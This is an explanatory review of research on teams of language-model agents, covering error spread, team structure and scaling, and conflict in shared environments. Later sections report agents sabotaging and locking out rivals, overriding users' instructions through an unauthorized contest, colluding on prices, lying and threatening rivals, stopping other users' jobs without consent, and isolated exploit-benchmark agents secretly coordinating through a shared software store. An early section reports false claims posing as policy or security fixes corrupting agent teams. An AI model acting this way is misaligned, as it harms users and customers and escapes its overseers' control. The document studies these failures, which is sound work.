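| Fully connected | n − 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 9.9 |

With these rates, an error dies out in a ring of any size. It starts to grow in a fully connected group once there are seven agents, and in a star once there are 27.

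### Why larger teams may not follow the formula

These results assume that β stays the same as the group grows. Xie et al. do not divide the entries in *A* by the number of colleagues an agent reads, so each additional colleague adds a full extra chance of infection. If they did divide them, ρ(A) would be 1 in all three layouts, and group size would not affect the threshold.

Their measurements suggest that β changes with the group's layout. In groups of five, it was 0.67 in a star and 0.37 in a fully connected group. The fully connected group had twice the spectral radius, ρ(A), but each message was only about half as infectious, so the product of β and ρ(A) was nearly equal in the two layouts, at 1.3 for the star and 1.5 for the fully connected group.

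A larger experiment also found that an agent's response depends on how many others it can see. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) placed 1,000 agents built on Mistral 7B in social networks. Each agent learned how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, then decided whether to share it too. An agent almost never shared the post when 2 of the 10 accounts it followed had done so. When 20 of 100 had, the probability that it shared ranged from 20% to 94%, depending on the post.

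The researchers recorded one agent's responses for every relevant combination of contacts and shares. Simulations based on these records closely reproduced how far posts spread among live agents. When they averaged the responses over the number of contacts, the predictions were wrong. In a network with hubs, the averaged responses implied that almost any number of initial sharers would set off a large cascade, but in the live population 6–15% of the agents had to share initially. An infection rate from a team of five is therefore a poor basis for predictions about a team of 100.

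### How well the infection model fits

Xie and colleagues tested their model on groups of five agents over five rounds, with 20 runs for each layout. They planted a meaningless codeword instead of a false statement and counted the agents that repeated it. The model's predictions were typically within 3 to 7 percentage points of the observed share of agents that did so. On records of simulated attacks that used false claims, the typical error was about 17 points.

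The close fit to the codeword runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose β and δ separately for each layout and fitted each curve to only four points. A stronger test would be to measure these rates in one layout and use them to predict the results in another.

The experiment did not really test the threshold either. The fitted correction rate was between 0 and 0.025, so the stars and fully connected groups were far above the threshold. The researchers did not test a ring, but they did test a chain in which each agent reads only the one before it. The chain's ρ(A) is 0 because no message can return to an agent that has already passed it on. The formula therefore predicts no sustained growth, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents, because an error can pass through a whole team once without circulating. Xie and colleagues describe the threshold as a rough guide,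 not a calibrated measure of risk.

Their tests on working teams don't depend on the formula. They planted an outdated notice about a data source in teams of three or four agents built with six popular toolkits. The error reached every agent with five of the toolkits and 89% of agents on average with the sixth, even though the teams included reviewers. In two toolkits with a central coordinator, an error that started with the coordinator reached everyone, while one that started with an ordinary worker reached only 10–16% of the team.

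The wording of the false claim also mattered. In most cases, a bare false claim rarely affected the final result. But when the researchers presented it as company policy or an urgent security fix, it corrupted 77–100% of results in five of the toolkits and 32–52% in the sixth.

### Checking claims before they spread

Xie and colleagues also built a safeguard that checks each message between agents before delivery. It splits the message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. Claims that follow from the record pass, and claims that contradict it go back to the sender for correction. The fastest setting labels the remaining claims as unverified and lets them through. The strictest setting checks each one with a language model and a collection of reference facts.

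The table shows averages over three toolkits and three ways of wording the false claim. A result is usable if it is complete and free of the planted error.

| Method | Free of the error | Usable | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| Safeguard, fastest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Safeguard, strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |
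| Existing tool that blocks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |

Blocking whole messages stopped many errors but usually stopped the work too, while removing individual claims let the agents continue. When the safeguard identified false claims but did not block them, only 3% of results were free of the error, compared with 2% without a safeguard.

The safeguard slowed the spread of errors but did not bring the teams below the model's threshold. In one team with a central coordinator, the strictest setting cut the final share of infected agents from 80% to 4% and the infection rate from 0.42 to 0.04. But the fitted correction rate also fell, from 0.08 to 0, so the model still predicts that an error would grow if the team worked for long enough. The safeguard was also less effective against some attacks. When the false claim looked like a security fix, 23% of that toolkit's results still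 contained it, even at the strictest setting. The researchers built the collection of reference facts themselves, and a company choosing a new supplier may have no such collection.

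## Dividing work among agents: orchestrators, peers and the cost of adding members

In most of the experiments so far, every agent worked on the same question. Companies also use teams in which each agent does part of a job that is too long or too varied for one. To choose a supplier, for example, a user could have one agent study the bids, another contact references and a third check shipping times. Splitting the job saves time, but each agent has information about only its own part, and the team needs a way to combine their results.

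### Four ways to organize a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four common kinds of team. Each team had three workers, and two of the four kinds also had an orchestrator.

Independent workers each do the task alone and submit a result. A program then joins the results without checking them, comparing them or taking a vote. If one worker reports that supplier B is cheapest and another finds that B's price leaves out freight, the final report contains both statements. Kim and colleagues left out the vote to see what parallel work achieves by itself, so these teams are weaker than groups that vote.

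A team with an orchestrator works as follows:

1. The orchestrator splits the job and gives each worker a part.
2. Each worker takes up to three steps, such as a web search, and reports back.
3. The orchestrator compares the reports and hands out new assignments, for up to five rounds.
4. The orchestrator writes the final answer.

Here the orchestrator both decides and checks, and nobody checks it for mistakes. It sees only the workers' reports, so if the worker that read B's bid leaves freight out of its summary, the orchestrator can't take freight into account.

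Peers have no leader. They work separately, read and check one another's findings, and respond, repeating this for three rounds before settling on an answer together. Like the hidden-profile groups, they can lose information when a member doesn't mention something only it knows. They also spend much of their effort reading.

A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its workers can also message one another. The orchestrator still makes the final decision, and results go through two kinds of checks. The danger is that a worker may act on another worker's message that the orchestrator never sees. Misread messages, conflicting assignments and similar coordination failures occurred at a rate of 12.4% in hybrid teams, compared with 3.2% in peer teams and 1.8% in teams with only an orchestrator.

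### When a team beats one agent

Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from small ones such as GPT-5 nano up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran each model in five arrangements on six sets of tasks, except for one model that was no longer available for two of the sets, which made 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same tools and, by design, the same total amount of computing, so a single agent could take more steps than each member of a team.

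| Task | One agent's success rate | Change with independent workers | Change with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The changes are relative. The best result, +80.8%, is a rise in success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, and the worst, −70.0%, is a fall from 56.8% to 17.0%. Peers did better on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%) than either kind of team in the table. Averaged over all tasks and arrangements, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent.

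The financial tasks suit a team because their parts don't depend on one another. One worker can read regulatory news while a second goes through company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator combines what they find. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting the wall. In a team, the orchestrator gave the recipe to one worker, had a second check an inventory that everyone could already see, and left the crafting, which was the only necessary job of the three, to a third.

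Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. In the two programming task sets, the rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set. It failed for office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time and peer agents working together still did better.

They call the shrinking benefit from extra agents their most robust finding, but it did not pass their strictest test (p = 0.105), which allows for the fact that results from the same task set resemble one another. A different result did pass, that teams do well on the same tasks as single agents. The shrinking benefit remains plausible, because an agent that already succeeds most of the time leaves a team less to improve.

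A company that can afford its best model for only part of a team should probably use it for the workers. On web research, a weak orchestrator with strong workers beat a strong orchestrator with weak workers in all three model families, by 2 to 5 percentage points. Each comparison used about 100 questions, so any one of these gaps could be due to chance.

### The price of each extra member

A turn is one round of reasoning and response by one agent. Single agents took 7.2 turns per task on average, independent teams 11.4, peers 26.1, teams with an orchestrator 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns, *T*, for a team of *n* agents:

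T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

With an exponent of 1.724, doubling a large team multiplies the turns by about 3.3, because each new member adds its own work and gives the others more to read and answer. If each agent did only its own work, the exponent would be about 1 and doubling the team would double the turns. The formula gives 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten.

When the token budget is fixed, taking more turns leaves fewer tokens for reasoning in each one. Kim and colleagues put the average budget at 4,800 tokens per task, which allowed a single agent about 670 tokens per turn and a hybrid team about 110. They conclude that in teams of more than three or four agents, each agent can do too little reasoning.

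The exponent is less certain than its three decimal places suggest. Most of the teams had three or four agents, and only the four-agent teams had an orchestrator, so the curve partly reflects how the agents were organized rather than how many there were. Among three-agent teams, peers took more than twice as many turns as independent workers. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, teams built on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, well above the supposed limit. Teams of peers built on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

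The budgets may not have been equal, either. On average, single agents and teams with an orchestrator succeeded almost equally often (46.6% and 46.3%), but single agents had about three times as many successes per token. If these figures are right, the teams used about three times as many tokens. That would have favored the teams, making their losses in Minecraft stronger evidence against using teams and their gains in finance weaker evidence for it.

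### What "17 times the errors" means

Error amplification in the study was 17.2 for independent workers, 7.8 for peers, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks, which is 1.2 times the 53.4% failure rate of single agents, so the 17.2 figure does not mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as often as a single agent.

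The larger figures come from the transcripts and estimate how much extra work failures between agents caused. It is unclear what they measure for independent workers, who never exchange messages. Once Kim and colleagues allowed for other factors, error amplification also had no clear effect on success.

The success rates are better evidence that checking helps. Independent workers did worse than teams with an orchestrator on five of the six task sets. This also fits the earlier finding that errors spread through messages. An orchestrator can stop a false statement before it reaches the final report, but an orchestrator that accepts the statement can pass it to the whole team.

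### What the equation can predict

Kim and colleagues combined their measurements into a 20-parameter equation that predicts a team's success rate. On combinations not used to fit the equation, its R² was 0.373. An R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average success rate, and 1 means they are perfect. At 0.373, the typical error is about four-fifths as large as the error from always guessing the average.

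Most of this predictive power comes from the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents. An equation using only these variables and four parameters scored 0.360. Adding 16 parameters for overhead, message frequency, error amplification and similar quantities raised the score by 0.013. The gain may be small partly because Kim and colleagues measured these quantities once for each arrangement and used the same values for every task, so the values added little information beyond which of the five arrangements a team had.

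The equation was better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores. It picked the best of the five arrangements for 87% of the held-out combinations, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a version that used only model capability. But those combinations came from the same six task sets. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole task set and tried to predict its success rates, the equation did poorly.

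The equation also failed to predict the best type of team for newer models. Kim and colleagues tested it on web research with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. All three have the same general capability score, so the equation predicted that each would succeed 52.1% of the time alone. They scored 45%, 36% and 34%. It also predicted that a hybrid team would be best for every model, with a score of 56%. The hybrid teams scored 39–44%, and for each model, a team with an orchestrator or a team of peers did better, at 48–50%.

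The 87% figure is therefore useful to someone running one of these models on these kinds of task. A company with a new model or task would learn more from testing a single agent and two or three kinds of team on 50 of its own examples.

### Earlier claims that more agents help

Earlier studies were more optimistic about adding agents. Chen Qian and colleagues built networks of cooperating agents called MacNet and reported in 2025 that performance follows a logistic curve as the network grows, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Kim and colleagues cite a survey that found no universal pattern.

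Differences in the tasks explain part of the disagreement. Earlier tests mostly used self-contained problems, such as writing one short function, and teams of five reached 89% on a popular test of this kind. If one agent gets the function wrong, the others can outvote it. In Kim and colleagues' tasks, agents act on a shared situation, so a wrong move changes the situation for every agent, and a later vote can't undo it.

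Another part may be that larger teams usually receive more information. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) discusses a proof by Ao and colleagues that if a team has both a different structure and more tools, documents or text to work from, a comparison can't separate the effect of the structure from the effect of the extra information. For example, a team of five agents may beat a single agent because it read five times as much.

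Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried to hold information constant by having Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 100 prediction-market questions under five arrangements, all with the same tools and instructions and no web search. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they could not rule out chance as the explanation for the differences between arrangements. But forecasting without a search tool gives agents little work to divide, so this test is better evidence about discussion than about division of labor.

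### Forty-five agents looking for bugs

In August 2026, Anthropic described two trials with much larger teams. In the first, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security vulnerabilities. Each had its own virtual computer and the same instructions, and all could post on a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent made the final decision on whether each vulnerability was real and new.

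Anthropic compared this team with its usual method, in which independent agents each search an assigned part of the code. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 21. The two methods had different budgets and search areas, so this more than tenfold difference is not a direct measure of the team's advantage.

| | Independent agents | Team | Ratio |
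|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 21 | 266 | 12.7 |
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million | 4.2 |
| Found per million tokens | 3.2 | 9.9 | 3.0 |
| Found per million tokens, core code only | 3.2 | about 4.9 | about 1.5 |

The last row is included because about half of the team's finds lay outside each project's core code, the only place the independent agents were told to search. Anthropic judges the two methods comparable within the core code. The row may understate the team's performance, since the team used some of its 27 million tokens to search elsewhere.

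The team chose its own targets, which probably explains much of its advantage. Anthropic didn't test independent agents with the same freedom and no forum, so the trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from cooperating and how much from searching more widely. Some agents did build tools and specialize in particular kinds of vulnerability, which a forum may well encourage.

Both methods found only 12 of the same vulnerabilities, so the team missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. A company that wants to find as many as possible should therefore use both methods. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, as a team built on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 vulnerabilities.

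### Building a game with 10 to 80 agents

Searching for bugs is easy to divide because an agent that misses one doesn't hold up the others. The work in Anthropic's second trial was harder to divide. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. The agents again had their own computers and a forum, and they kept their code in a shared repository.

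Programmers in such a project work on a copy of the code and submit each change as a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the main version. If two agents rewrite the same lines, their proposals conflict and somebody has to reconcile them. Anthropic found that the share of pull requests the agents had merged by the end fell as teams grew, most steeply with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Teams of 80 agents using these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests and left most unmerged.

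A team can avoid conflicts by never touching the same files, so Anthropic also measured code sharing. For each file an agent worked on, this is the proportion that other agents wrote, and the agent's score is an average that gives more weight to files it mostly wrote itself. Suppose an agent wrote 80% of one file and 10% of another. Others wrote 20% and 90% of these files, so its score is

(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.28

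An agent that shares no files scores 0. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but their typical agent worked mostly in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both merged a high share of its pull requests and shared a good deal of code.

Anthropic gave the teams three kinds of instructions. Some teams were told only to form groups and cooperate. Others received a list of groups to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. In the third version, one agent was the CEO and assigned work to the rest. The instructions made little difference, and the games were bad in every case. They did not run at human speed, and players could not make sense of the controls.

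Calling an agent the CEO doesn't give it a sensible plan or good judgment about what makes a game enjoyable, and the changes from 80 agents still have to be fitted into one program. The CEO result is weaker evidence against orchestrators in general, because a developer can build an orchestrator into the software that runs the team, as Kim and colleagues did, instead of just telling agents to obey one. The amount of merged code also measures only activity, and Sonnet 5's agents didn't produce a game worth playing even though they worked together better than the others.

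### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The largest team so far to solve a major problem had about 10,000 agents. In September 2026, an OpenAI system resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. It proved that the equations for the motion of a fluid can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time, even when the fluid starts at rest. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the work was organized:

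1. Staff launched groups of agents, built on an unreleased model, on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and message others in their own group.
2. Different groups received different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some tried to prove that the fluid's motion always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down.
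3. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution.
4. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful ideas and passed these on to other groups.
5. One group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first launch.
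6. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a program can check every logical step.

People therefore did much of the orchestrating. They decided which problems should get more agents and when groups should exchange ideas, and they switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model during the run. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. How the 10,000 agents divided the work among themselves is not public.

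The agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. The peer agents in Kim and colleagues' study sent one about every 450 tokens, if the stated budget is right. Long stretches of separate work between messages may be one reason why communication didn't overwhelm such a large team.

How the work is checked matters even more. A mathematical proof needs only one successful attempt, so thousands of failed ones do no harm as long as something can recognize the one that succeeds. The proof-checking program Lean does this without relying on the agents to agree. The company choosing a supplier has no such program, and neither did the teams building games.

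The run shows that a team of this size can solve a problem that had been open for about 90 years, but not how reliable such teams are, because OpenAI ran it only once and published no comparison with teams of 100 or 1,000 agents. It is unlikely to be repeated because of the cost, which executives put in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

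### How teams fail

Success rates don't reveal where a team went wrong. For that, researchers read traces, which are full records of what the agents wrote and did. Cemri and colleagues produced the best-known classification in 2025, called MAST, short for Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. According to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's summary, it draws on more than 1,600 traces from seven software frameworks and sorts failures into 14 types in three groups. In the supplier example, they might look like this:

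- System design: nobody's instructions say who should check freight, so each agent leaves it to the others.
- Misalignment between agents: one agent learns that B has raised its price, while another continues to calculate with the old one.
- Verification: the last agent approves the recommendation without checking that the sums add up.

Cemri and colleagues attributed 79% of failures to specification and coordination rather than to the limits of the underlying model, but these causes are not fully separate. A more capable agent might notice that nobody had checked freight and check it unasked. In Anthropic's game trial, newer models merged far more of their work than older ones did under the same instructions, so a better model can reduce failures that look organizational.

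*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, from October 2026, classifies 3,211 failed discussions among open-weight models under six headings. Agents failed to recover from a mistake in 94.9% of them. This figure means little on its own, since a group that ends on a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover.

The comparison with 500 successful discussions is more informative because the labeling didn't take the outcome into account. Even among these discussions, 91.2% had at least one mistake.

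| Type of failure | Successful discussions | Failed discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the problem | 8% | 60% |

Successful groups reasoned badly as often as failed groups did. The difference was whether an agent corrected the mistake before the group settled on it. When a group adopted one agent's mistake, it often did so in the second round, when agents first read one another's answers.

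The same study found that going from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures. Reasoning errors became rarer, but groups suppressed correct minority answers more often. Giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect. A hierarchy stopped groups from switching back and forth but didn't make them right more often, which fits with Anthropic's experience with CEO agents. Letting agents look up documents helped far more, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

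We have little direct evidence on which of these failures newer models have reduced, because both classifications rest mostly on older or smaller models. The clearest improvement is in abandoned work, since recent Claude models merge most of what they write even in teams of 80. Agents built on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did this largely by staying out of one another's files, which reduces conflicts but gives them few chances to correct one another. Among the newer models Kim and colleagues tested on web research, independent workers built on Gemini 3.0 Pro did 11% better than a single agent, while those built on GPT-5.2 did 22% worse. This suggests that even models of the same general capability can differ in whether they need their work checked.

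## Agents that meet in a shared environment: conflict, collusion and unplanned cooperation

Most of the groups discussed so far used a procedure designed to produce a joint outcome, such as a vote, a protocol or an orchestrator. Agents can also affect one another without such a procedure, because they use the same server, sell in the same market or spend from the same budget. Suppose the company's purchasing agent and marketing agent share an account. If the marketing agent spends first, the purchasing agent may have to pick the cheapest supplier, although nobody asked the two to decide anything together.

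*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents fail to cooperate even though they have the same goal. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market. Cooperation can therefore be good, as when agents end a conflict by agreeing to stop undoing one another's work, or bad, as when sellers form a cartel by agreeing to stop undercutting one another's prices.

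Hammond and colleagues point out that agents trained to serve their own users faithfully can still come into conflict if those users' interests diverge.

### One agent per user, or one agent for everybody

Many everyday cases fall between miscoordination and conflict. Colleagues who share a budget want different things, but most of them would accept a sensible compromise. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested up to five recent models in 77 scenarios of this sort. They compared a coordinator, a single agent that served every user, with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message one another. The scenarios came from four environments, and 74 of them form a public test called MAMUBench:

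- Token budget: agents for 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight allowance of tokens that is too small for all their jobs.
- Merge queue: agents for four programmers must get fixes tested and merged before a deadline, with only one or two machines for testing.
- Clinic: agents for 17 to 52 callers contact a fully booked clinic. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent has to move a routine appointment and rebook that patient.
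- Personal assistant: agents for 4 to 16 people fill a shared food order or split the cost of a booking. One person has made a specific request, such as having only a side dish.

The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in the first three.

| Environment | Measure of success | One agent for everybody | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
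| Merge queue | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time, displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth environment, the coordinator honored the person's request about twice as often as the teams did. The teams fell short for different reasons, so different changes helped.

With the token budget, no agent took charge of deciding which jobs mattered most. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own raised the Claude teams' scores at every size. When the lead had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. GPT and Qwen agents instead imposed priorities by stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did this. Runs with such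 interference usually scored higher, so a developer who looks only at the group's score could end up rewarding it.

A similar problem in the merge queue had a simpler solution. Telling every Opus 5 agent the release manager's order of priority brought the team to about 97% of the best achievable value, with or without a lead. This test had only three scenarios.

In the clinic, the Opus 5 agents usually had the information they needed. In 80% of the cases where a patient's details arrived over several calls and the team missed the deadline, some agent had all the details by the end of the run. The agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Paliskara and colleagues told them not to offer alternatives to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. With these instructions, the team's success rate rose from 71% to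 95%, compared with 84% for the coordinator. But the coordinator ran without these instructions, so part of the gain probably reflects better instructions rather than better coordination. Opus 5 teams also did better when the agents could not message one another directly and relied on the clinic's shared notes and calendar.

The personal assistants mostly failed because of timing. The agent that placed the order had received the person's request in 94–99% of runs, but the message had reached the text it was working from in only 47–67%. Letting only a lead agent place the order helped no more than running the same case again. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46% for a plain rerun.

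A coordinator can manage conflicts between agents only if it sees every user's request, which is practical for colleagues in one office but much less so for customers of different companies. Sharing a goal doesn't remove the difficulty of coordinating. *CooperBench* (2026) found that coding agents working together did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload.

### When every agent takes too much

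Agents can also exhaust a shared resource, even when each one acts sensibly in its own interest. In one trial, Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

If a shared system picks requests at random, an agent that asks 30 times a second is 30 times as likely to be picked as one that asks once a second. Each agent gains by asking more often, whatever the others do, until the requests clog the system. This is more likely when the agents are copies of one model, because they tend to come up with the same idea at the same time.

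Anthropic saw something similar in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the group does best if everyone cooperates, but each player can gain by defecting. Although the agents could talk, they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply cut their total reward.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which Piatti and colleagues tested whether groups of agents could share a resource without using it up. They tested 15 models in three scenarios, and the resource collapsed in 43 of the 45 combinations of model and scenario. A central forum where agents agree on limits may help, but Anthropic expects this to depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

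### A town where money stops moving

Agents can also do the opposite and leave resources unused. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 agents in a simulated copy of a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 businesses. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and some owned businesses where they could set prices and pay wages. The software tracked every rupee. Most of the 91 runs lasted two simulated weeks and used the model Qwen3.8-27B.

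When the researchers raised tourist arrivals from one every two hours to six an hour, business revenue grew 4.62-fold. The number of businesses making sales rose 1.50-fold, and their average revenue rose 3.07-fold. Workers' total wages rose by only 3%, which could be chance, and their share of revenue fell from 90% to 20%. Owners changed the price of only about 0.3% of menu items, regardless of how many tourists came.

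In another test, 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each, about a fifth of a typical agent's wealth. Thirteen days later, they still held 96.7% of the money. People typically spend 20–50% of a windfall, although economists usually measure this over months.

It isn't odd for an owner to leave menu prices unchanged or for a worker to save, and the stagnation appears only in the town as a whole. The cause may be simple, however, because the menus came with prices already filled in and agents rarely used the price-setting tool, about 18 times in 28,000 tool calls in a typical run. Reminding owners that they can raise wages and prices might change the result, but Regmi and colleagues did not test this.

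Replacing Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome compared, and typical wealth fell by 23%. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect, though this comparison covered only six matched pairs of runs. The agents' wealth rankings would have looked fixed in a two-week trial, but they shifted more in longer runs. The correlation between starting and final rankings was 0.96 after two weeks, 0.83 after 12 weeks and 0.75 in the single run that lasted 26 weeks.

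### Three agents with incompatible orders

In the town, agents seldom got in one another's way. Anthropic set up a trial in which agents could not avoid doing so. It told three copies of one model to rewrite the same server program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. The trial lasted four hours, with 120 runs per model.

With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work and protected their own. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

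- Force: one agent locks the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent refuse to continue.
- Truce: all the agents agree on a way to end the conflict.
- Unsettled: the four hours run out first.

Runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce 98% of the time. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours. In many of the truces, agents apologized, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to step in.

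The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. Agents built on Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace with them. Anthropic concludes that greater capability doesn't reliably make agents more cooperative, and can let them use force sooner.

Agents can also reach a truce without giving users what they asked for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language ran fastest, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor Rust. Because the three orders were incompatible, stopping early to ask a person would have been better than fighting or holding a contest that nobody had authorized.

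### Sellers that stop competing

Agents that cooperate this easily may also cooperate when their users' customers need them to compete. Economists study price competition with a Bertrand game, in which several sellers offer the same product and buyers choose the cheapest. Suppose three sellers each pay 10 per unit, and 90 customers will each pay up to 15 for one unit. If all three sellers charge 15, each sells 30 units and makes a profit of 150. A seller that cuts its price to 14 sells all 90 units and makes 360. The others then undercut it, and the price falls towards 10.

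If the game repeats, a seller may hold back for fear of a price war. By slightly undercutting the others, it can earn nearly 450 once, and then nothing if the price war never ends. If there is always a probability δ of another round, keeping the high price earns 150 / (1 − δ) on average, which is more than 450 when δ is above 2/3. For *n* sellers, the condition is

δ > 1 − 1/n

Eight sellers therefore need a probability of more than 7/8. A cartel is harder to sustain with more members, but its members don't need to exchange messages.

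Anthropic ran games of this kind with three to eight agents, each seeking the highest profit for itself. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

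Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, since competition also drives identical products to the same price. A price that stays above the competitive level is stronger evidence. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 agents' prices drifted above that level without any communication, and came close to those of a full cartel when the agents could talk.

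*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) cites work by Syrnikov and colleagues in which only strict enforcement of rules curbed collusion. It also notes that such studies often have only two sellers and fixed rules for how they interact, which makes collusion easier than in most real markets.

Training can make such behavior more or less likely. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a simulated competition between vending-machine businesses in which Claude agents lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds. Anthropic attributed this behavior to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents. The behavior disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

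Buyers may not notice that they are getting a bad deal. *Guardrails Between Agents* describes a week in which Claude agents bought and sold real goods for 69 Anthropic employees and closed 186 deals. People with stronger models got better results, and those with weaker models did not notice that theirs were worse. If suppliers A, B and C let agents set their prices, the company could receive three inflated bids. Even if its five agents chose the best bid every time, the company would still pay too much.

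### How isolated agents built an organization

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began working together on a large scale. The company had launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code as proof. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reconstructed what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

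The agents ran on separate virtual computers but downloaded software from the same internal store, where they could see traces of one another's activity and leave text for others to find. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Late on July 8, an agent decided its task was one of these and left a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 1,200 agents eventually took part.

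Agents had already used the store as a message board in June. OpenAI erased those messages when it replaced the store on July 6 for security reasons. According to Anderson, OpenAI had not noticed the earlier board. Agents started another one after the messages were erased.

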